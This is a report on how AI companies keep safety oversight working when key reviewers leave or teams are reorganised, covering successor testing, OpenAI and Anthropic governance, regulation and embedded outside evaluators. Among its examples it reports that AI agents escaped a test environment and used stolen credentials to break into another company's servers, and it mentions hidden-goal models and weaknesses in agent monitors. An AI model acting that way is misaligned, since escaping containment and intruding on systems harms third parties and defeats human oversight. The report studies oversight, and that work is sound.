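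The material also needs sound reports, because otherwise a reviewer who rejects everything would appear to catch every flaw. Mistakes on the sound reports also help explain a low score. If E misses flaws but never rejects a sound report, E may want too much evidence before speaking up, which a manager can correct with one conversation. If E rejects six sound reports out of 20 and still misses nine flaws, a conversation won't be enough.

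Suppose A finds 16 of 20 planted flaws and E finds 11. The rates are 80% and 55%, a gap of 25 percentage points. Some of that could be luck, since another 20 flaws might have suited E better. Treating the two scores as separate samples, the standard error of the gap, which measures how much it would typically vary from one test to another, is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.80 \times 0.20}{20} + \frac{0.55 \times 0.45}{20}} \approx 0.143$$

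Multiplying the standard error by 1.96 gives a margin of 28 points on either side of the observed 25-point gap, so the 95% interval runs from about −3 to 53 points. Intervals calculated this way would contain the true gap in about 95 of 100 such tests.

The test was too small to show whether E is good enough. Because the interval includes zero, the difference between A and E is not statistically significant, and a manager could easily misread that as showing E is as good as A. But the interval also includes a gap of 50 points, at which E would find well under half as many flaws as A.

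With 80 flaws and the same two rates, the standard error halves and the interval runs from about 11 to 39 points. E is then very probably worse than A, though perhaps not by much. The larger test would take each reviewer 160 hours, or four working weeks, if each report takes an hour, each flawed report has one flaw, and half the reports are sound. Putting five flaws in each flawed report would save time, but a tired reviewer might miss all five, so they provide less evidence than five flaws in separate reports. The least time-consuming solution is probably for A to review some of E's monthly practice cases too, and for the team to collect the results over a year or more.

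The team can get more out of the 20 flaws it has by comparing the verdicts case by case. A and E saw the same flaws, so a flaw that both found, or both missed, tells the team nothing about which of them is better. Only the flaws that one found and the other missed do. Writing $b$ for the number that only A found, $c$ for the number that only E found, and $n$ for all the flaws, the standard error becomes

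$$\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b + c - \frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

Scores of 16 and 11 can come from quite different patterns.

| Both found | Only A found | Only E found | Neither found | 95% interval for the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 5 | 0 | 4 | 6 to 44 points |
| 9 | 7 | 2 | 2 | −2 to 52 points |
| 7 | 9 | 4 | 0 | −9 to 59 points |

In the first row, E found nothing that A missed, and the interval is much narrower than before. In the last row, A and E tended to find different flaws, and the interval is wider. Pairing therefore makes the comparison more precise when the same flaws are hard for both reviewers, which is likely if A trained E. With 80 flaws, the pattern in the first row would give an interval of about 16 to 34 points.

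The formula is only approximate for such small numbers. In the first row, A and E disagreed about five flaws, and A was right every time. If they were equally good, each disagreement would be like a coin toss, and all five would favour the same person 1 time in 16, or about 6%. This suggests that A is better, but a careful manager would want to test them on another ten or twenty flaws before relying on the result.

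The pattern also affects what the team does next. If E is replacing A, E's total of 11 matters most. If both are staying, the last row is the best result, because together they found all 20 flaws. In the first row, E adds nothing as a second reviewer. The five flaws that only A found may also have something in common. If all five were in the grading software, B could perhaps teach E to spot flaws like these in a week.

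A team that tests several candidates also needs to allow for luck in the top score. If three equally good people would each find 11 of 20 flaws on average, the highest score will typically be about 13. The team should retest the winner on new flaws before relying on the higher score.

### What the test misses

B can only plant flaws that B has thought of. A successor could find all 20 and then miss the first model that fails in a way nobody has seen. Models trained to have a hidden goal, like the one Anthropic's auditing teams investigated, are somewhat better test material because even their trainers don't know exactly how the goal will affect their behavior. But the test is still limited to goals the trainers thought of.

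People also miss less when they expect to find something. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered pictures. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. In the running example, about 8% of A's real results are misleading, so a test with flaws in half of the reports will probably make both A and E look better at spotting flaws than they are in ordinary work. B could occasionally slip a flawed report into E's ordinary work, as airports do with images of weapons on baggage scanners, but would have to reveal it before anyone acted on E's verdict.

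The test also does not show whether E would stand by a verdict under pressure, because rejecting one of B's reports delays no launch and no vice president challenges the decision. Better evidence of courage is whether E has ever told someone senior something unwelcome and kept saying it. While A is still there, E can also deliver the team's next real objection in person, with A in the room but not speaking.

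Drills can test part of this, such as how long a warning takes to reach someone who can act on it. OpenAI's 2025 framework gave safety drills a lower priority, on the grounds that continuous attempts to break the safeguards were a more durable approach. Those attempts test the safeguards but don't give a new head any practice at interrupting a launch.

Errors that A and E share are the hardest to detect. If their misses in the paired results were unrelated, miss rates of 20% for A and 45% for E would leave about two of the 20 flaws that neither found. The first row has four, which might point to a shared blind spot, although those flaws may just have been hard to find. If the whole team wrongly believes that some kind of result is safe, B will believe it too and never plant it as a flaw. Someone from another organisation could write a few of the flaws, preferably someone who has disagreed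 with A before.

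## Keeping authority in place when a team is reorganised

If the company reorganises the team before E takes over, E could pass every test of judgement and still be unable to stop a dangerous launch, even if nobody leaves.

Suppose the company moves the six-person team into its research division. A and E keep their jobs and their access to unreleased models. Before the move, A could stop a launch by telling the head of releases. Now A has to convince a research manager, who has to convince a director, who has to convince the vice president in charge of launches. If each of the three acts on 80% of the warnings they hear, A's warnings stop a launch only about half the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 51%). Each could reject some warnings without being hostile to safety, because each has other goals to weigh against them.

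A team's mandate can also shrink gradually. A manager might take one subject away from the team, move its computing budget into a shared pool, or lend two of its people to a product launch, and each step may be sensible on its own. The team's map of who can do what would not change, because it would still list A and E as able to stop a launch. After any reorganisation, the team therefore needs to check who must now agree before a warning has any effect, and who can overrule it.

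### Three reorganisations at OpenAI

Miles Brundage ran AGI Readiness, which advised OpenAI on how prepared the company and the world were for AGI. His job had been shrinking before he resigned in October 2024. According to Meyer (2024), in *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert*, Brundage had once worked on safety testing methods and current AI policy, but was left with only the problems of future superhuman AI. Senior policy hires had taken over some of his earlier research. His economics researchers were also moving to Ronnie Chatterji, the new chief economist, and Meyer thought this might have finally led him to resign. Brundage himself complained instead about the limits OpenAI put on what he could publish.

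In his farewell message, which Obsolete reprinted, Brundage told colleagues that the rest of his staff would join other teams. He was working with Joshua Achiam to pass some projects to Mission Alignment, a team Achiam was building. At least part of the work therefore had a named recipient, though Brundage left two days after announcing his departure. He also wrote that he had already told executives and the board much of what he thought OpenAI needed to do. His mandate seems to have been advisory, so a successor could inherit at most a right to be heard.

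Sixteen months later, those projects needed a new team. In February 2026, Platformer reported that OpenAI had disbanded Mission Alignment, moved its seven employees to other teams and made Achiam "chief futurist". In *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team*, Ropek (2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed the moves to TechCrunch and attributed them to routine reorganisation.

The name Mission Alignment makes the loss of the team sound more technical than it probably was. Ropek described a team working to make AI systems safe and trustworthy, but TechCrunch, as quoted by Ftrain, described one that explained OpenAI's mission to the public and to employees. Platformer's description is closer to TechCrunch's. Gizmodo's *Yet another safety leader at OpenAI has left* suggested that Mission Alignment was the successor to Superalignment, but there is little sign that it inherited Superalignment's research.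 Disbanding it therefore probably did little harm to OpenAI's ability to test models. It is much harder to say what happened to the projects that came from Brundage, because Achiam left the company in July 2026.

The reorganisation that July affected far more of OpenAI's safety work. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, was leaving after two years in a job that covered alignment methods and tests for dangerous capabilities. Zeff reported in Wired that OpenAI had put its safety teams under Mia Glaese, who went from vice president of research and head of alignment to vice president of research and safety. Saachi Jain, who had led safety teams before, became interim head of safety systems and reported to Glaese. *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss Who Does Not Report to Safety*, in the newsletter aidatumpoint, notes that Glaese reports to Mark Chen, the chief research officer. Both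 people directly above Jain are therefore responsible for research as well as safety.

Chen told staff that OpenAI was training models faster and releasing them more often, which had created "bigger coordination challenges around safety today than ever before". He wanted safety staff to influence models and launches earlier.

| Function | Successor | Reporting line | Powers kept | Company's reason |
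|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI Readiness: advice on preparing for AGI | Chatterji for economics; Achiam for some projects; other staff spread across teams | Chief economist for economics; otherwise not public | Advice only, as far as anyone outside knows | None in the statement it gave to Fortune |
| Mission Alignment: promoting the company's mission | No single successor; seven people moved | Not public | No known power over launches, before or after | Reportedly routine reorganisation |
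| Safety systems: alignment methods, safeguards, tests | Jain, at first as interim head | Glaese, then Chen | Not published; company leaders decide on launches | Earlier influence and better coordination |

The powers column matters most for judging whether a mandate has survived, but it is the least informative. OpenAI announced who would lead the work and whom they would report to, but did not publish any differences between Heidecke's former powers and Jain's current ones.

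On 18 August a spokesperson described Jain to The Next Web as "our head of safety", without the word "interim". OpenAI may have given her the job permanently, or the spokesperson may have shortened her title. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) reported that Sandhini Agarwal had left in July and that Chloé Bakalar, the head of ethics, had left after less than a year. Agarwal had chaired the Safety Advisory Group in 2025, but it isn't public whether she still chaired it when she left. A worried researcher could have gone to Heidecke, Agarwal or Achiam at the start of July, but all three had left by the middle of August.

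One of Axios' sources saw the wider run of executive departures as an overdue removal of underperforming leaders. That might be true of some of the commercial leaders, but it is no reason to think the safety leaders were bad at their jobs. Axios also cited a Wired report that the reorganisation of the alignment teams was messy.

In October OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, reportedly over leaks. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, the three denied being the source of a press leak and said they had followed the rules at the time in their dealings with outsiders. They wrote that their former colleagues were now afraid to speak and could only guess what was allowed. This is one side of a dispute, but if they are right about the fear, some of the people who stayed have stopped using authority that they still formally have.

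### Safety staff inside research teams

The best argument for Chen's merger is that safety staff who join a project late can't change much. Meyer repeats an earlier Fortune report that OpenAI's staff had only nine days to test GPT-4o for safety before its launch in 2024. That can be enough time to find a serious fault, but it is rarely enough to retrain a model. Someone who works beside the training team could ask for different training data months earlier.

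Working together also spreads skills. The safety researcher learns how colleagues trained the model, and some colleagues learn to read transcripts and recognise a suspicious score, so more people can cover for A. The Next Web added that warnings from a central team can be filed without anyone acting on them.

Spreading safety researchers across research teams can also make safety work less dependent on one leader. Superalignment relied heavily on Sutskever's standing with other executives. If five safety researchers each work in a different research team, five managers might speak for them, and reorganising one team would displace only one researcher.

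But each of those five managers also has a model to finish. Somebody still has to combine the separate findings, as with the split of Preparedness by subject, and none of the five researchers has direct access to the chief executive. TNW's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* reported that critics think a safety team inside research has less independence and less leverage to delay a product.

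Casey Newton gives a more cynical explanation for such reorganisations in Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* (June 2024), describing a sequence he had seen at Meta, Google and Twitter. A company hires idealists to build safeguards and takes their work seriously for a while. Then executives lose interest, the team's funding runs out, and some of its members go public. The company breaks up the team and announces that its work is now everyone's responsibility.

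Superalignment fits this sequence well, since OpenAI refused it compute and later moved its people to other teams. AGI Readiness fits partly, because Brundage's job narrowed before the team ended. The July merger fits less well, because OpenAI kept the safety teams and named the people responsible for them, and there is no public evidence that it had cut their funding first. Newton was also generalising from the cases that reporters hear about. When a company merges a safety team into research and it works, nobody has much reason to call a journalist. (Newton now discloses that his boyfriend works at Anthropic, an OpenAI competitor.)

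Counting objections before and after a merger wouldn't show whether it worked, because supporters and critics both expect the number to fall. Suppose a separate safety team catches some serious problems in a company's new models during training and others just before launch. If the merger works, researchers will fix more of these problems early and have less to object to at launch. But the number would also fall if the merger failed and people stopped objecting.

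| Serious problems | Separate team | Merged, and it works | Merged, and the independent voice is lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed during training | 4 | 10 | 4 |
| Caught by an objection at launch | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| Discovered after release | 2 | 0 | 6 |

Objections fall from six to two in both merged cases, so only the other two rows show which case has happened. A company can count early fixes straight away if it records what safety staff asked for, when they asked and whether anyone changed the model. Problems discovered after release take longer to count, and some may never come to light, so it would be wise to keep other records too, such as how much compute safety work gets each quarter, how much of their time embedded safety staff spend on it, and what happened to every objection. A director could also ask two executives separately who is responsible for a particular danger. If they give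 different names, probably nobody is responsible for it.

OpenAI slowed Astra in August and shelved another launch in October, which is evidence against the most pessimistic view of the merger. But both decisions followed test results that the company itself considered serious, and an independent voice matters more when the results are ambiguous. Outsiders also can't tell from these decisions whether safety staff now influence models earlier, which was Chen's reason for the merger.

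A company can put most of its testers in research teams and keep a few people outside those teams with the authority to stop a launch. Those few are then key people, and the company has to protect their authority as well as find successors for them.

### Ways to protect a mandate inside the company

One way to keep authority in place is to attach it to an office. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer is in charge of carrying out its policy on catastrophic risks. Under the October 2024 version, the officer approves decisions about training and releasing models, oversees the resources for carrying out the policy, and tells the board about serious breaches. The board must approve changes to the policy, so an executive can't abolish the office in an ordinary reorganisation.

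The office has changed hands once, in October 2024, when Jared Kaplan took over from Sam McCandlish. Both were Anthropic cofounders who stayed at the company, so Kaplan could easily ask McCandlish about old decisions. But Kaplan was also the chief science officer, so, like Glaese, he was responsible both for making models more capable and for judging whether they were safe. The policy reduces this conflict a little by letting staff take complaints about the officer to the board.

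An office still needs a deputy. If the officer resigns on a Friday and a launch is due on Monday, the deputy should have the officer's full powers from that Friday, and the board should have a fixed deadline for appointing a permanent successor. The deputy should preferably work in a different part of the company, so that one dispute or reorganisation is less likely to remove both people.

Reporting to the board lets safety staff go past an executive who won't listen. At OpenAI, that means reporting to the Safety and Security Committee, which is part of the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company. Under commitments OpenAI made to the attorneys general of California and Delaware in October 2025, the committee can halt a model's release. The Foundation has appointed Paul Christiano to its board and to the committee. He led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017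 to 2021 and later evaluated advanced models for the US government, so he can probably judge a technical result without relying on an executive's summary.

Directors may not know that someone has left, so a departure doesn't automatically trigger anything on this route. The company needs a rule that the committee is told within a few days about any vacancy in a listed safety function and who is covering it. Remaining staff also need to be able to speak to the committee without a manager present.

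A reserved budget protects the work from less visible cuts. OpenAI's promise of compute for superalignment failed partly because nobody specified how much would arrive each year. A more useful promise would be 20,000 chip-hours a week for dangerous-capability tests, whoever runs them. If the key person left or the company dissolved their team, the chip-hours would remain reserved for the tests, and only the board could reduce them. A budget can't replace the key person, though, and a successor with poor judgement might waste most of it. Executives may also come to treat the reserved amount as the most the work will ever need.

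Requiring notice before a team is dissolved would give directors time to ask questions. For example, the company could be required to send the committee a list of the team's functions 30 days in advance, along with who would take over each one, who would manage that person and which powers would lapse. The team's leader would comment on the list separately. European banks already have a similar rule: they can't remove their head of risk management without prior approval from the directors who supervise the executives.

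The month of uncertainty after notice is given could itself lead people to look for other jobs. A company could also avoid the rule by moving people out one at a time instead of dissolving the team, so the rule should also apply when, say, a third of a team moves within three months.

Exit interviews are the cheapest of these measures, but they are useful here only if an independent director conducts them and departing employees know they won't lose their shares for being honest. The director should also interview people who have been reassigned, since they may have lost the same mandate without leaving. One resignation may have personal causes, but if three people in a year say that nobody answered their warnings, the directors have evidence of a common cause while some of the team is still there. A second interview six months later might be franker, because former employees no longer need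 a reference by then.

Korbak and colleagues had to give their account in a public letter to the Safety and Security Committee and two other oversight bodies. In it, they said nobody had ever raised with them a rumoured allegation about a board-level memo. If a director had interviewed them before they left, the director could have heard their answer and compared it with the company's account.

### What other industries do when someone leaves

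British financial regulators come close to legally requiring a good handover. Banks, insurers and the largest investment firms must record what each senior manager is responsible for. When a senior manager leaves, the firm must tell the regulator within seven business days. It must also take reasonable steps to give the successor the information they could reasonably expect to need, including information about unresolved problems and any concerns the regulator has raised. The official guidance recommends including opinion and judgement as well as facts and figures, which is good advice for A's handover too.

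The duty also applies when a manager's responsibilities change, so a reorganisation can trigger it even if nobody resigns. If OpenAI had been a British bank in July 2026, Heidecke's departure and Glaese's expanded role would probably both have required a handover. Jain could have stood in for up to 12 weeks before needing the regulator's approval, although the regulators proposed in 2025 to let a stand-in continue while they considered an application. These rules don't guarantee that the new manager will have any influence over colleagues, and a manager who has just been dismissed may not write a helpful handover note.

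An American nuclear plant with one reactor must have at least two senior operators and two other operators on every shift while the reactor is running, all licensed by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. A senior operator must be in the control room the whole time. If somebody unexpectedly drops out, the standard operating conditions allow the plant two hours to restore the crew. After that, the plant is breaking the terms of its licence, whatever its reasons.

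An AI company could adopt a version of this rule by refusing to approve any launch unless two qualified reviewers had examined the results. If A left and only E was qualified, launches would have to wait. This would give executives a strong reason to train a third reviewer before they needed one. Deciding who is qualified would be hard, because no licence exists for judging whether a model is safe. A company could test its reviewers with planted flaws and set a minimum score, but it might be tempted to lower that score when under pressure to launch.

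Investment fund contracts can protect investors who have backed particular people by naming those people in a *key-person clause*. If enough of those named leave, or stop giving the fund the promised share of their time, the fund must suspend new investments, though it can usually complete deals it has already agreed. The Institutional Limited Partners Association, which represents investors in such funds, recommends making the suspension permanent unless a large majority of investors votes to lift it within 180 days.

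The part about time would suit AI safety well because it covers reassignment. A clause of this kind would have counted Aleksander Mądry as lost when OpenAI moved him out of Preparedness. For the invented team, if both A and E stopped reviewing results, the clause could let the company keep running its existing models but bar it from launching a new one until the board accepted a successor.

Such a clause would also let A and E block a launch by resigning together, which some people would regard as an advantage. But the company would have an incentive to name reviewers who were unlikely to object or leave, and might end up with a stable team that rarely found anything wrong. The board, or somebody outside the company, should therefore choose the reviewers.

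### What the new AI rules require

The EU, California and New York have written rules for the companies that build the most advanced models. These rules focus more on who is responsible for safety than on what happens when that person leaves.

| Rules | Responsibility | Resources | When a key person leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI (2025) | Defined at board, executive and team level | Staff, money, information and compute suited to the risks | No specific duty |
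| California's SB 53 (in force since January 2026) | The company publishes its internal governance practices | No specific duty | No specific duty |
| New York's RAISE Act (due to take effect in January 2027) | Largely as in California | No specific duty | No specific duty |

The EU code contains the most detailed rules of the three. It is voluntary, but signing it is one way for a company to show that it complies with the EU's AI Act, and OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed. A company can meet the code's requirements on responsibility by giving oversight to a board committee and making the heads of research and products answerable for the risks their work creates. A different executive, who must not also run research or product development, monitors those risks. Someone else gives the board independent assurance that the system works.

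This is close to the mixed arrangement described above, with safety work inside research and a check outside it. A vice president for both research and safety couldn't be the monitoring executive, so if OpenAI follows this part of the code, someone other than Glaese must hold that job. The code also allows other arrangements, so her title alone doesn't show a breach.

The code includes compute among the resources, which would have helped the Superalignment team, at least in principle. But it sets no amounts, and a company can argue that almost any allocation suits the risk. It also doesn't require a deputy, a limit on vacancies, a handover, or notice before a company dissolves a team. A company must review its safety framework at least once a year, so it could break up a team soon after one review and not reconsider the effects until the next.

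California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. They must describe the internal governance that puts the framework into practice, but the law doesn't require a named safety officer or a minimum budget. The law does more to protect staff who raise concerns. A large developer can't punish an employee who assesses serious risks for reporting a catastrophic danger, and it must provide an anonymous channel for such reports. Its directors must receive the reports and the company's responses at least quarterly, so they can learn of some concerns before the staff who raised them leave.

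The version of the RAISE Act that the New York legislature passed in June 2025 went further on responsibility, and would have required companies to designate senior personnel to ensure compliance. Later amendments brought the act much closer to California's law. The office that oversees it will be part of the state's Department of Financial Services, which already requires banks and insurers to appoint a chief information security officer who reports to the board at least once a year. That requirement could serve as a model if New York ever wants a similar post for AI safety.

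Companies could fill some of these gaps themselves. SB 53 requires large developers to follow their own published frameworks. If a company promised in its framework to have a deputy, a 60-day limit on vacancies and a reserved budget, California's attorney general could enforce those promises with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The company could still remove the promises, but it would have to publish the new version within 30 days and explain why it had removed them.

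## Keeping some of the capacity outside the team

If A moves to a rival, A's company loses a reviewer, but the field of AI safety doesn't. For example, several researchers who left OpenAI's Superalignment team continued similar work at Anthropic.

Some of what A could do is still lost in the move. A can read a transcript as sceptically as before, but no longer has access to the old company's models, test records or monitoring systems, and can't ask B how the test software picks its questions. The old company still has all of these but has lost the person who could make sense of them. Even very skilled people probably lose something this way, like the heart surgeons whose practice helped only at the hospital where they gained it.

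The field loses capacity when someone gives up safety work, as Mrinank Sharma seemed to be doing when he left Anthropic to study poetry, or when a contract keeps them idle. California law voids almost all agreements not to join a competitor, so a researcher in San Francisco can usually start at a rival right away. British courts enforce such agreements if they are reasonable, and Business Insider reported in 2025 that some Google DeepMind staff in Britain had to wait up to a year before joining a competitor.

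The field can also become more fragile without losing anyone. Suppose three companies each employ one specialist who can tell from a model's internal workings whether it has recognised a test, and each company has a 10% chance per year of a reorganisation that takes its specialist off the work. If the reorganisations are independent, the chance of all three happening in the same year is 0.1%. If all three specialists move to the company with the best reputation for safety, one reorganisation there could take them all off the work. The chance of losing all three in the same year then rises to 10%, and the other two companies have no specialist. The flow of engineers from OpenAI to Anthropic suggests that some concentration is already happening.

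### What a leaver may pass on

In May 2024, Vox reported that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise the company or mention that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused risked losing their vested equity. Daniel Kokotajlo refused, and said this equity was about 85% of his family's wealth. Sam Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that the clause allowing this embarrassed him. Within days, the company told former employees that it would not cancel their equity and released them from the ban on criticism unless the ban was mutual.

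OpenAI did not release anyone from confidentiality, which covers the company's private information whether or not it makes the company look bad. This duty is separate from a ban on criticism, which covers opinions, even about facts that everybody knows. There are good reasons to hold safety staff to confidentiality, because they know which prompts get dangerous answers out of a model and what unreleased models can do.

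In July 2024, whistleblowers complained to the US Securities and Exchange Commission that OpenAI's agreements had illegally discouraged staff from taking concerns to regulators. California's SB 53 now protects staff who report catastrophic dangers, but it doesn't let anyone take test results to a new employer.

Here is roughly what A could pass on after leaving OpenAI, before and after these changes. The legal line between general skill and private information is often disputed.

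| What A might want to pass on | Under the 2024 agreement | Now |
|---|---|---|
| How to read a transcript sceptically | Usually allowed | Usually allowed |
| The opinion that the company rushes its tests | Forbidden | Allowed, without confidential details |
| Private prompts, or results for an unreleased model | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| A warning to California's attorney general about a catastrophic danger | Discouraged, according to the whistleblowers | SB 53 protects it while A works there; less clear afterwards |

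The field therefore gets A's skill and perhaps A's criticism, but not the evidence behind the criticism. A company can improve on this by publishing its test methods while A is still there, so that A can keep using and teaching them after leaving.

Confidentiality is less of an obstacle when A helps E, A's own successor, because the old company owns the information and can let A discuss it with E. A's new employer is more likely to be the obstacle, since it may not want its staff advising a competitor. If A is leaving on good terms, the old company could arrange to pay A to answer questions for a few hours each month, and settle this before A's last day, while A is still free to accept.

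### Three dismissals in October 2026

OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers shows how losing staff can affect work that depends on contacts outside the company. In July 2026, OpenAI revealed that a swarm of its AI agents had escaped a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face's servers, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI let two AI safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, examine its internal records, and METR published a detailed report in late August. Tomek Korbak was METR's technical point of contact at OpenAI, and Mikita Balesni also worked on the investigation.

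Around the start of October, OpenAI fired both of them and Jasmine Wang, who co-led its safety cases programme. According to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers* (2026), the company said on X that "a thorough investigation" had found that they broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. It called this a breach of trust and denied that the dismissals were related to safety concerns or speaking out. In a statement for NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), OpenAI added that all three had broken its policies more than once and the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluator.

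The three describe their firings differently. Korbak said OpenAI told him, without putting anything in writing, that he was fired for how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote in a post quoted in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026). Balesni said OpenAI told him he had been speaking too much to outside safety organisations and implied that he had leaked its intellectual property, which he denied. Wang said she was told she was fired for opening an executive's email. By her account, she had access to the inbox for recruiting, had asked IT to remove that access, and reported the mistake within minutes.

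OpenAI hasn't disclosed the specific violations, so outsiders can't check its account. Korbak and colleagues wrote that the company was still developing its policies for the Hugging Face investigation while it was under way. That makes it more plausible that someone broke a rule in good faith, which would be a weaker reason to dismiss them. But Korbak and colleagues could respond only to the allegations they had heard, and OpenAI says there were others.

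Korbak's roles matter more for key-person risk than who was right. As METR's contact, he had to know which records existed, what METR had already seen, and how to explain a confusing log to someone outside the company. He had also worked on why OpenAI's newest models had become harder to monitor. Forlini reports that a security guard took Korbak's badge and walked him out of the building, so he probably had little chance to hand anything over. But METR had published its report about a month earlier, and much of what the investigation found was already written down.

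Balesni's role was probably harder to transfer. He was guiding talks between AI companies on keeping their models *monitorable*, meaning that people can detect bad behaviour by reading the reasoning a model writes out before it acts. A company that gives this up might get a more capable model, so each has reason to want the others to commit first. According to the three, Balesni had the support of senior colleagues and removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them. His counterparts at other companies had to trust him to describe OpenAI's position correctly and keep theirs confidential. A successor could inherit his documents in an afternoon but would have to earn that trust again. People elsewhere might now hesitate to share a draft with anyone at OpenAI.

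The dismissals also removed Korbak and Balesni through a common cause. Both had worked on monitorability and on the Hugging Face investigation, so each was an obvious person to cover for the other.

OpenAI doesn't appear to have said publicly who took over either role. It kept its formal relationship with METR, announcing a new agreement in November, and Lama Ahmad, OpenAI's frontier assurances lead, spoke publicly for the programme. It's unclear whether she or anyone else now does Korbak's technical work. There is even less evidence about the talks between companies. OpenAI said it agreed with the three researchers' recommendations, which included industry-wide coordination on monitorability, but that aim could easily lapse without a named person responsible for it.

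The field kept more of the three researchers' capacity than OpenAI did. They had started a position paper on monitorability with people from across the industry before they joined the company, and they can continue that research anywhere. But they can't examine OpenAI's next model to see whether the problem has got worse.

### Outside evaluators as a reserve

A company can keep some of its oversight capacity in another organisation before it loses anyone. Evaluators used to get little more than a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing at that stage could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Many dangers also depend on what surrounds a model, such as whether the company's monitors cover every place where it runs. An *embedded evaluator*,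 who works inside the company for a while, can learn about these things, which make up much of what A knows.

In September 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and then Sam Altman of OpenAI promised independent evaluators the kind of access employees have. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had started work. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced work with four organisations.

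| Company and evaluator | Extent | Subject | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and METR | Six people, with ongoing access | Risk assessments | METR's own conclusions; Anthropic can require some redactions |
| OpenAI and Apollo Research | Six people for four months | Whether models try to undermine human control, and whether anyone would notice | Two reports; OpenAI can request redactions |
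| OpenAI and METR | One very large training run at first | Misaligned behaviour that OpenAI's tests may have missed | METR's findings, with possible redactions and delays |
| OpenAI and Transluce | Six weeks on site | Whether OpenAI's own alignment tests measure what they should | Findings for the company and the public |
| OpenAI and Goodfire | Researchers placed in the company | Models' internal workings during training | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some findings public |

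Anthropic's arrangement is broader. *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that METR's staff have company equipment and a workspace. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that Anthropic can't veto what the staff publish.

OpenAI's evaluators have narrower jobs. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said only two of the four seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and none could read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee OpenAI hasn't pre-approved contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to other staff, that the industry has no standards for this work yet, and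 that it expects to deepen the relationships. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of evaluators but thought the terms fell short of Altman's promise.

The dismissed researchers had feared that OpenAI would use their firing as a reason to give evaluators much less access. The terms are narrower than Altman's September pledge, but that doesn't show that the dismissals were the reason. The three had also asked for clear rules on how staff may work with outsiders, and a list of approved employees does make the rules clearer.

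If A left, evaluators like these could do part of A's work. In the earlier example, A catches three of the year's four misleading results and E, an inexperienced successor, catches one. An experienced outsider who doesn't know the company's systems might catch two. If E and the outsider both review everything and their misses are unrelated, together they catch 62.5% of the misleading results (1 − 0.75 × 0.5), or 2.5 a year, which is nearly as many as A catches.

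But the evaluator has to be there when A leaves. If A leaves at a random time in the year, there is a one in three chance that a four-month project will be under way, and about a one in nine chance for a six-week project. The evaluator's contract must also cover the work. Transluce, for example, reviews the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests, but *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* doesn't describe a role in approving a model on OpenAI's behalf.

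An evaluator who takes over A's reviews also stops being independent of them. If METR approved a test result in A's place and later assessed the company's safety work, it would be reviewing its own decision. Anthropic lists independence among the things evaluators need. An evaluator that gives a second reading for a few weeks, with E still signing the verdict, loses much less independence than one that replaces A permanently. No evaluator in these agreements appears to have the power to stop a launch, so evaluators can't take over that part of A's job.

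They can more easily report that a function has gone, but only within limits. Suppose E tells someone from Apollo that nobody has read the failed sabotage runs since A left. Apollo can publish what it learns from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, for example from a review log with no entries after A's last day. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions, so readers would at least know that something was missing. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain such limits an essential part of the agreement.

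A company could make such reports much more likely by giving one evaluator a list of its oversight functions and who performs each one, and telling the evaluator about any change. None of the five assessments is mainly about staffing, so a vacancy unrelated to the behaviour or training run under study could otherwise go unnoticed.

Gyges (2026) answers no in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, arguing that METR has too few staff, is too close to the company socially, and has no authority that Anthropic couldn't revoke. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies. The point about revoking access matters most for a reserve. If the dispute that drove out A and E also led the company to end the evaluators' access, an outside reviewer would offer no more protection than a third colleague in A's team. But Anthropic has announced the arrangement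 publicly, so it couldn't end it quietly, and METR's departure would warn outsiders that something was wrong.

Outside evaluators depend on key people too. A single METR staff member spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring its AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. Another skilled outsider might not have found the same ones. METR now works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, so losing a few people there could weaken the check on both companies at once.

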